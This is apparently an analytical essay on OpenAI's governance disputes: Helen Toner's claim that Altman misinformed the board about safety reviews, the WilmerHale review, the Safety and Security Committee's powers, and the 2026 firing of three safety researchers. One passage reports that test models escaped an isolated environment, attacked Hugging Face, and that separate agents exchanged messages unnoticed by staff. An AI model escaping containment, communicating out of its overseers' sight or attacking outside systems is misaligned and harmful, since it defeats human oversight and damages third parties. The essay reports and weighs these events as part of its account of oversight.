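Altman would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. His explanation closely follows the neutral language of the review, which he could cite without having to discuss any particular statement.

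The trial made public much of the material that WilmerHale presumably saw, including parts of Sutskever's memo and some of Murati's messages. It does not seem to have revealed the firm's conclusions, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any more of them since March 2024. Farrow suggested that this could change if the company sells shares to the public, because section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand certain company records. They might not get much, because the firm delivered its findings orally. Some of OpenAI's directors have told The New Yorker that the doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation", as one of them put it.

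## The reply from Bret Taylor and OpenAI

Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Sam Altman have publicly disputed Toner's account. They have relied mostly on the WilmerHale review, and none of them seems to have said whether Altman gave the directors accurate information about safety procedures. Their answers still deserve some weight, because Taylor and Summers heard the lawyers' findings and Altman knows what he told the board.

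### The replies of May 2024

A couple of hours before finishing the episode with Toner, The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Taylor replied instead, writing that OpenAI was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". According to Taylor, WilmerHale had found that the firing did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the company's finances, or several other matters. He added that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation.

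On 30 May, Taylor and Summers published a longer reply in The Economist, which had carried Toner and McCauley's article four days earlier. They wrote that they did "not accept the claims" the former directors had made about events at OpenAI, and that the special committee had carefully considered the "ample input" both had given to the review. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quoted them as saying they had been in "nearly daily contact with the company" for six months and had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during that time.

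Taylor and Summers pointed out that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, which is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses them as Altman's choices. Toner partly supports them. She told The TED AI Show that employees had heard they must choose between the company's destruction and Altman's immediate return with a new board "of his choosing", and that the final settlement was neither.

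In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus accepted that some of the Economist reply was true but doubted that it was written in good faith. The motives behind the reply are hard to judge from outside, but it is easier to check whether its arguments answer what Toner said.

### Altman's own answers

Altman also responded on the day of the Economist reply, speaking by video link to a United Nations conference in Geneva. Keaten and Chan, in *OpenAI’s Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*, described him as "fending off thorny questions" for part of the session. When the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, raised Toner's criticisms, Altman said, "I disagree with her recollection of events." According to SHOOTonline's version of the story, he added that Toner genuinely cared about a good outcome from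 artificial general intelligence, but that he didn't want to get into "a line-by-line refutation".

Altman's denial is better than Taylor's in one respect, because Altman was present for the conversations Toner described. But he didn't identify anything she had misremembered. He had good reason to be brief, since he was speaking on a conference stage, a poor place for a detailed rebuttal, and Musk was already suing him. He has since given partial answers about the ChatGPT launch and the OpenAI Startup Fund, but apparently not about safety procedures.

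On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. His answer adds little to his general denial, since he was disagreeing with testimony he said he didn't know about. Molo's summary was also imprecise, because Toner had stopped short of accusing Altman of lying about safety.

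Altman also testified that he was not trying to deceive the board, and he blamed the firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His testimony and Toner's claim about safety procedures could both be true, because she said the information was inaccurate, and information can be inaccurate without any intent to deceive. Altman may even have conceded part of her case by citing miscommunication, which implies that the directors came away with a wrong or incomplete picture. Neither Bloomberg Government nor The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo asked Altman about the Deployment Safety Board. A direct question about the three GPT-4 enhancements would have been much more useful than asking him whether he was trustworthy.

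Another of Toner's examples was that Altman constantly called himself an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he used to run, although he has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. Molo challenged him for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning the indirect interest. That interest may be very small, but even a small one contradicts a claim of "no financial interest".

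### Who holds which office now

Taylor now chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Summers resigned as part of a wider withdrawal from public roles after lawmakers released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, according to *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025), so his departure seems unrelated to Toner.

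Altman is still chief executive and a director of the Foundation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised a report in The Verge that Greg Brockman now runs the company day to day. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only Adam D'Angelo is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

At the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman resisted the question for a while and then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

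### A finding about motives

Taylor's main argument relies on a finding about why the directors fired Altman, but Toner's claim is about what Altman told them while he was in charge. Suppose a head teacher assures the school's governors several times that fire drills have taken place when they haven't. The governors may dismiss the head because they no longer believe him, without thinking that the building is about to burn down. An investigator could then correctly report that fear of fire did not cause the dismissal, and the governors would still be correct to say that the head had misinformed them about fire drills.

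WilmerHale's finding is therefore compatible with Toner's claim. It even matches her statement to The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about trust, not AI safety.

Taylor's defenders could reply that "product safety" should be read broadly to include the procedures for reviewing products. On that reading, WilmerHale found that misinformation about safety reviews played no part in the firing, which would contradict Toner's account of the board's reasons. But that finding wouldn't show that the information Altman gave the board was accurate. The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with the evidence, because Sutskever's memo to the directors had a section on the Deployment Safety Board, and WilmerHale accepted that a lack of candour was the board's real complaint.

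In The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had "necessitated" replacing Altman. The original finding was that the decision "did not arise out of" concerns about "product safety or security". "Any kind" is broader than that and could easily cover a worry about misleading reports on safety reviews. But "necessitated" sets a much higher bar, because directors can have a good reason to dismiss someone without being forced to do it. Toner had given the safety misinformation as one example of a pattern that had destroyed the directors' trust, and had not said that it made the firing unavoidable.

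Reuters presented the reply as a response to allegations that safety concerns had "necessitated" the firing. Readers could easily have concluded that the former directors had made that claim and that an independent review had disproved it.

### The general denial and the character reference

Taylor and Summers refused to accept the former directors' claims but did not say which ones were false, so their response is hard to test. Taken literally, it covers Toner's statement that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT, but they did not dispute that statement when they defended the launch. Their general denial therefore doesn't establish that they disputed everything Toner said. They may have thought that she had some facts right and exaggerated their importance.

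Neither man was on the board in 2022 or for most of 2023, so they could not contradict her from memory. They knew what Altman had told the old board only from the review, other people and documents.

The two directors did have first-hand knowledge of how Altman treated them. But their praise covers roughly December 2023 to May 2024, and for about half of that time they were supervising WilmerHale's investigation into him. Most chief executives would be unusually forthcoming in that situation. Directors also can't notice an omission until they learn what was left out, and Toner said it took years of incidents before the four directors who fired Altman agreed that they couldn't believe him.

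Their experience is still some evidence of Altman's honesty, since two outsiders in almost daily contact with a company might be expected to catch a habitually dishonest chief executive in at least one lie within six months. But Altman could have become more candid because the firing had frightened him or because the new directors asked better questions. In either case, his conduct in 2024 would be weak evidence about what he told a different board in 2022.

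Taylor and Summers also called Altman "consistently collegial with his management team". Murati's complaints about his management mostly concerned an earlier period, so they don't directly contradict this. But two weeks before the article appeared, Jan Leike had left OpenAI over disagreements with its leaders that he said had reached a "breaking point". Colleagues can disagree seriously and stay polite, but the directors might have mentioned that OpenAI had just lost the two leaders of a safety team.

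### The employees' letter

The 95% figure in Taylor's statement is accurate, but it shows only that employees wanted Altman back. Most of them had never attended a board meeting and could not have known what he told the directors about safety reviews.

Even a signature from someone who did know didn't show that they thought Altman was honest. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter after accusing him of dishonesty, and fear for the company's survival was reason enough to sign whether or not they trusted him.

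Toner gave The TED AI Show several explanations for the staff's behaviour. She said that employees believed OpenAI would collapse without Altman, that some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares in a planned tender offer, and that people were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She had obvious reasons to prefer these explanations to the possibility that employees thought the board was wrong. Many probably did, since the directors had given them almost no reason for the firing. The letter is therefore better evidence that the board handled the firing badly than that its complaints about Altman were false.

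### Why the reply still counts for something

OpenAI has a better argument than the ones Taylor stressed. Toner and McCauley told WilmerHale's investigators what they knew, and the investigators also had other witnesses and internal documents. If this evidence had shown that Altman repeatedly lied to his directors about safety approvals, WilmerHale would probably have considered that grounds for removal. Taylor and Summers would also have taken a considerable risk by keeping him, because dozens of witnesses knew parts of the story, and a leak or a lawsuit could have shown that the new directors had ignored proof of serious misconduct.

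A lawsuit made many of the old board's complaints public, but reports of the trial do not describe proof of a series of deliberate lies to the directors about safety. So the review and the trial both make the most serious interpretation of Toner's words somewhat less likely.

They weaken what Toner actually said about safety procedures much less. WilmerHale could have found that Altman was wrong about the GPT-4 approvals, attributed the error to carelessness, and still told Taylor that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. In that case, Toner would have been right about the inaccurate information, and OpenAI could have published the same summary.

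Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had "thoroughly examined" the issues Toner kept raising. If that included safety procedures, they could have said in one sentence that the lawyers had found Altman's statements on the subject accurate. They gave some detail about ChatGPT, so they weren't avoiding specifics altogether. Toner's safety claim was harder to answer because she had given no date or model, but they had access to the review and could have asked the lawyers what she meant.

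### The Safety and Security Committee

Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers also responded to the former directors' concerns about AI safety by pointing to steps the new board was taking. Better oversight in 2024 could help prevent later directors from ending up in Toner's position, but it wouldn't make Altman's earlier statements any more accurate.

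The main example was the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had created on 28 May 2024, the day Toner's interview came out. OpenAI (2024) announced that Taylor would lead it, alongside three other directors: D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of safety systems and security. At first, six of the nine members were Altman or people who worked under him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

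Fortune (2024) immediately pointed out that Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny. Two days later in Geneva, Altman said OpenAI was still discussing "how to implement governance" and declined to elaborate. Taylor and Summers were therefore mostly describing plans when they cited the board's work on safety.

The committee became much more independent in September 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman had left it. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) restated this power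 in an update on its voluntary safety commitments for the Paris AI summit.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured further commitments in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to reorganise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee stayed with the nonprofit and could stop the release of a new product. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

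In the same Inquirer report, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The group found this encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

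In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The delay suggests that employees can slow a release, but the committee may have had no part in the decision.

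### Paul Christiano's appointment

Earlier that month, Paul Christiano, who openly doubts that OpenAI is managing its risks well enough, had joined the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested early versions of GPT-4. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

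The difference matters because almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two directors, including the committee's chair, had to serve only on the nonprofit board. Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only such director. Christiano, appointed about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to be the second.

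In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, Taylor and Summers's assurance that Altman had been forthcoming with them counts for very little, because outsiders can't check it.

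D'Angelo was also on the committee in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Nakasone and Seligman probably were too, because OpenAI still listed both as directors that year.

### Where the committee gets its information

Toner's basic complaint was that the directors couldn't believe the chief executive, who was the board's "main conduit to the company". Under the 2024 rules, "company leadership" briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. This is better than relying on one person, but the executives who provide the information may also want to release the model.

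The committee has other sources of information. OpenAI promised it regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, and reports on how models behave after release. The Delaware terms also give the nonprofit access to the company's employees. Kolter and Christiano can read a technical evaluation and see what is missing, which a director without their training might not be able to do.

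The committee seems to have no staff of its own to look for problems. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make charitable grants.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why this matters. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain says that a team at OpenAI noticed in May that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. It also says that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required", and that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

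The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If OpenAI's leaders didn't know or didn't understand what was happening, even an honest briefing would have left the directors uninformed. An independent investigator talking to the technical teams might have heard about the messages in May, but might not have recognised the danger either.

Access to employees also helps only if they are willing to speak. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026, they warned the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The committee's members have more ways around the chief executive than Toner had, but they still depend heavily on the company to find and report problems. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on its mission how it had kept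 the committee informed as the incidents came to light, and how the committee responded.

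## How much weight a departing overseer's claim can bear

Most of what outsiders know about Altman's dealings with his directors comes from people who have since left OpenAI. Toner had a duty to supervise the company and spoke about it after leaving. Courts regularly have to judge the credibility of interested witnesses. The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions*, which federal judges in California can adapt for civil trials, list factors jurors may consider, including how well the witness was placed to know the facts, her memory, her interest in the outcome, any bias, and whether other evidence contradicts her. Jurors may believe all, part or none of what a witness says.

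It also helps to ask how precise a former director's claim is, whether documents support it, how free she was to speak, and what she lost by speaking. Toner does well on some of these tests and badly on others, and the results vary by statement.

### What Toner could see and check

Toner was in a good position to know what Altman told the board because she was on it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he believed she lived in Washington at least part of the time and did not attend every board meeting in person. That would have limited what she learned informally at the office, but directors who attend by video can still hear what the chief executive tells the board.

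Toner had less direct knowledge of many other matters. She could not watch the Deployment Safety Board at work or know whether Altman believed what he was saying. Even her statements about what "the board" did not know go a little beyond her own experience, since Altman could have told another director something privately.

Her 2024 claim that the board was given inaccurate information about safety procedures "on multiple occasions" was also imprecise. Nobody can disprove it without knowing which occasions she meant, so it was easy to make. The later account of the GPT-4 approvals is much riskier for whoever supplied it, because OpenAI could release the panel's records if the account were wrong. That detail makes Toner's claim easier to test, but it became public through Keach Hagey's book, so it doesn't make her interview any more careful.

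The approvals story is also the claim that documents best support, because Toner looked at the paperwork herself. But the paperwork would show only what the panel had decided. Unless somebody wrote down what Altman told the directors, the evidence for it is the memory of the people who heard him. Outsiders have not seen the approval records, so they have to trust that Toner read them correctly.

### Her reasons to shade the account

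Toner had voted to remove a successful chief executive, nearly all his employees had objected, and she had lost her seat within days. If Altman had been honest with the directors, her best-known decision would have been a serious injustice as well as a failure. She therefore had a strong interest in remembering his statements as misleading. Even a sincere person with such an interest may come to remember an ambiguous remark as a false one.

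When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever in 2025, she suggested another motive, sympathy for Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's association. He remembered much more about the weekend after the firing, when the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled Toner as the director who most supported the proposal, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

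Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission.

That must have sounded appalling to people who had spent years building the company. It makes more sense from a nonprofit director whose duty was to the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, though he was sure these were not among them. The merger talks also came after the vote, when the company had no settled leader. Still, Toner was evidently less attached to OpenAI's survival than most people there, and may have been quicker than another director to think badly of how Altman ran it.

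Any sympathy Toner had for Anthropic matters more for some of her statements than for others. When she says that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job, she is interpreting his behaviour, and a reader should allow a good deal for her point of view. Her statement about how many GPT-4 features the panel had approved concerns a fact that such sympathy could not change.

### The delay, the missing examples and the oath

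Critics can reasonably ask why Toner waited six months to mention safety procedures and then gave no dates. She kept quiet on advice until WilmerHale's inquiry ended in March 2024, which leaves less than three months of the delay unexplained.

The section on the Deployment Safety Board in Sutskever's memo makes it unlikely that safety was an afterthought, which would be more worrying. Toner may have emphasized the subject more later, but she did not invent it in May 2024.

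Confidentiality is also a reasonable explanation for the missing examples. But an honest director bound by it and a dishonest one using it as an excuse would give much the same vague interview.

Her 2025 deposition is a better test. She testified under oath in a lawsuit where OpenAI's lawyers could compare her answers with the company's records, and she gave details about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who had been bluffing about undisclosed examples would have been in difficulty.

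Testifying under oath does not give a witness more access to information, and Toner's complaint under oath was broader than her 2024 complaint, so the later statement does not automatically confirm the earlier one. The two are at least compatible. The Ninth Circuit warns jurors not to treat testimony as untrue merely because it differs from other testimony, and the same allowance seems fair for two statements one person made a year apart.

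Toner says a lawyer for OpenAI had already accused her of breaching her duties before she spoke out, and she risked further legal trouble by criticising a company with far more money than she had. But she also stood to gain, since her account defended her reputation and helped her argue for regulation. The risk she took is mild evidence that she believed what she said, though people can also take large risks for mistaken beliefs.

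### Witnesses who share a source

Toner's supporters can reply to these doubts that several other people agree with her. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described Musk's lawyers using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner together to attack Altman's credibility. One unhappy director might be mistaken, but it seems much less likely that two senior executives and several directors all were.

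That is a good argument if each of them learned the facts separately. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive misled people about a safety review, and a witness then says that he did. She could be mistaken or malicious, so assume she is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Her statement triples those odds to 9 to 7, which is a 9 in 16 chance, or about 56%.

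A second, equally reliable witness was also there and has never discussed it with the first. If she says the same, the odds triple again to 27 to 7, a probability of 79%.

Suppose instead that the second witness only repeats what the first one told him, and that he would have believed her whether or not her accusation was true. Once the reader knows that she made the accusation, his repeating it is no more likely if it is true than if it is false, so the odds stay at 9 to 7 and the probability at 56%. Ten more people repeating her accusation in the same way would not change these numbers.

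Real witnesses often fall between these cases. If the second witness had made a few checks of his own, his support might multiply the odds by one and a half instead of three, and the probability would rise to about 66%.

The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo is close to secondhand testimony. It passed from Murati through Sutskever's memo to the three outside directors, so at least five people could have repeated it by November 2023. As far as the public evidence shows, only Murati had heard Altman make the statement.

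Sutskever's testimony shows that the accusation existed in 2023, before Musk sued and before Murati ran a competing company, so neither can have led her to make it up. The testimony doesn't rule out that she misunderstood Altman or Kwon at the time.

The shared source also weakens the argument from a pattern of incidents. Many weak allegations can add up to a strong case when they come from different people, because it would be odd for all of them to be wrong. But much of Sutskever's memo came from one person, Murati, including its example of Altman setting her and Daniela Amodei against each other. If she tended to interpret Altman's behaviour too harshly, that would affect every item she supplied.

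The directors did not rely wholly on her, though. According to The Verge (2026), Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own, which implies that the directors already had some. Sutskever also had first-hand complaints about Altman's management. So there was some independent evidence for a general lack of candour, but much less for the charge about GPT-4 Turbo.

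Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals without relying on Murati or Sutskever. She compared what Altman had said with records that staff had made for another purpose. That gave her far stronger evidence than a second person's opinion would have, but everyone else has only her report of what Altman said and what the records showed. Hagey's book can't count as independent confirmation while her sources for the story are unknown.

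Witnesses with separate sources can also have a common interest. Toner, McCauley and Zilis each knew from her own experience that Altman had not told her about ChatGPT. But Toner and McCauley had to defend the same vote, and they had written an article together. Zilis had no part in either, but she had close ties to Musk. The three accounts of the launch still support each other considerably, because Zilis's reasons for bias differ from those of the other two.

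### Three claims that people run together

Toner did not claim that OpenAI broke a safety promise or released a model it should have held back, though readers may infer either from a report that the company "misled its board about safety". These are three separate accusations, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would prove it | Who could best supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke a published safety commitment | The text of the commitment and proof of what the company did | Outsiders for the text, employees for the conduct |
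| The company did not follow an internal procedure | The internal rule and the records of the review | Staff who ran the review |
| The company misinformed its overseers | What the overseers heard and what was true at the time | Overseers for what they heard, staff or records for the truth |

A story about GPT-4 Omni, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is an example of the first accusation. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team later felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product before testing began. But staff can complete a test in a hurry, so to prove a breach one would have to know what the promise required and which tests OpenAI left out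 or did badly.

The India test belongs mainly under the second accusation, because Microsoft tested a model before the panel had approved it. GPT-4 Turbo apparently falls outside that accusation, since Murati sent the model through the review.

Toner's third accusation, made in 2024, could be true even if OpenAI followed its procedures perfectly. Altman could have told the directors that the panel had approved three features, discovered his mistake, and kept the other two back until the panel approved them. The directors would still have had false information, but the company would not have released anything without approval. A company can also skip a review and tell its directors so, which would be bad for safety without misleading anyone.

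When these events took place, OpenAI had no published framework that set rules for reviewing and releasing dangerous models. Its Preparedness Framework came out a month after Altman was fired. OpenAI did have its Charter and, from the summer of 2023, its promise to the White House. But that promise came after the GPT-4 approvals and the India test, and neither document specified what Altman had to report to his directors about the Deployment Safety Board. Toner's account is therefore not evidence that OpenAI broke its published safety framework. She did not say that it had, and the framework did not exist yet.

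The distinction became less sharp once the new framework promised to keep the directors informed. A chief executive who misinformed the board about a review covered by that promise could now also be breaking a published commitment. In 2022, the same false statement from Altman would have been only a private failure toward the board that was supposed to supervise him.

### Jan Leike and the non-disparagement agreements

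Departing employees usually have the opposite strengths from departing directors. Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, less than two weeks before Toner's interview appeared. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that he accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He also wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

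Leike was an excellent witness to that last point because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for and what it had received. He was a less direct witness to OpenAI's overall priorities, since the head of any team can feel that the company neglects it. He gave no documents, and he joined Anthropic later that month, which is some reason for caution. But Altman wrote that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", whereas he later disputed Toner's memory of events.

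Morris reported that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days and moved its remaining members to other research groups. This fits Leike's complaint but doesn't prove it, because both of the team's leaders had just left, and a company might reorganise a leaderless team for ordinary reasons.

Leike's statement supports the broader idea that OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Some people have also treated it as confirmation of Toner's account, but he was not on the board and did not describe what Altman told the directors. His claim about computing power and hers about the approvals could each be true or false independently of the other. Showing that Altman misinformed the board about a review requires someone who heard what he told the directors and someone who knows what happened in the review. Toner could fill both roles for the GPT-4 approvals only because she asked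 for the documents.

Far fewer employees spoke than might have, partly because of OpenAI's exit agreements. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents containing such terms. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

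People do sign documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. If so, he was badly informed about an important rule at his own company. Being badly informed is also one of the innocent explanations for what he told the directors about GPT-4.

Because of the agreements, the silence of former employees before late May 2024 is very weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. Someone with valuable equity and a moderate complaint had good reason to keep quiet, so those who did speak were more likely to have strong convictions or less to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to give up equity that he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would do that for a complaint they did not believe, but his allegation about India was still partly hearsay.

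OpenAI had much less hold over Toner in this respect, because the independent directors had no equity to lose. Her main constraint was confidentiality.

### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee.

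Korbak and colleagues described three separate cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He wrote that he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the company failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes.

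OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing them over "safety concerns or speaking out" but did not elaborate on what each had done, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

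The researchers know what they sent, whom they consulted and what their managers told them, but not everything the investigators found. Like Toner, they had reputations to protect. They admitted that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "in real time". That fits their complaint that the rules were unclear, but it may also help OpenAI, because it means Korbak could not point to a settled rule permitting everything he did. Wang's account is more believable because she admitted opening the message when she could have left that out.

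Three people signed the letter, but that does not mean all three witnessed each case. Nothing in the letter suggests that Wang watched Balesni prepare his documents or that Korbak was present when she opened the email. Outside commentary adds little about the facts. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing it. That is a serious objection if the researchers' account is right, but the article relied mainly on the letter, public posts and press reports.

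OpenAI's answer has the same weakness as its answer to Toner, because it cited an investigation without publishing enough for anyone to test the result. The directors who fired Altman did something similar when they announced that he had not been candid but gave no example. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI could publish the policy it called clear, with the date it took effect, without revealing anything about the three researchers.

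The members of the Safety and Security Committee are better placed to judge the dispute than the public or the researchers. They can ask for the investigators' findings, compare them with the policy and question people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni could tell the committee about parts of daily safety work that a director would rarely see, but they can no longer ask to see the company's files.
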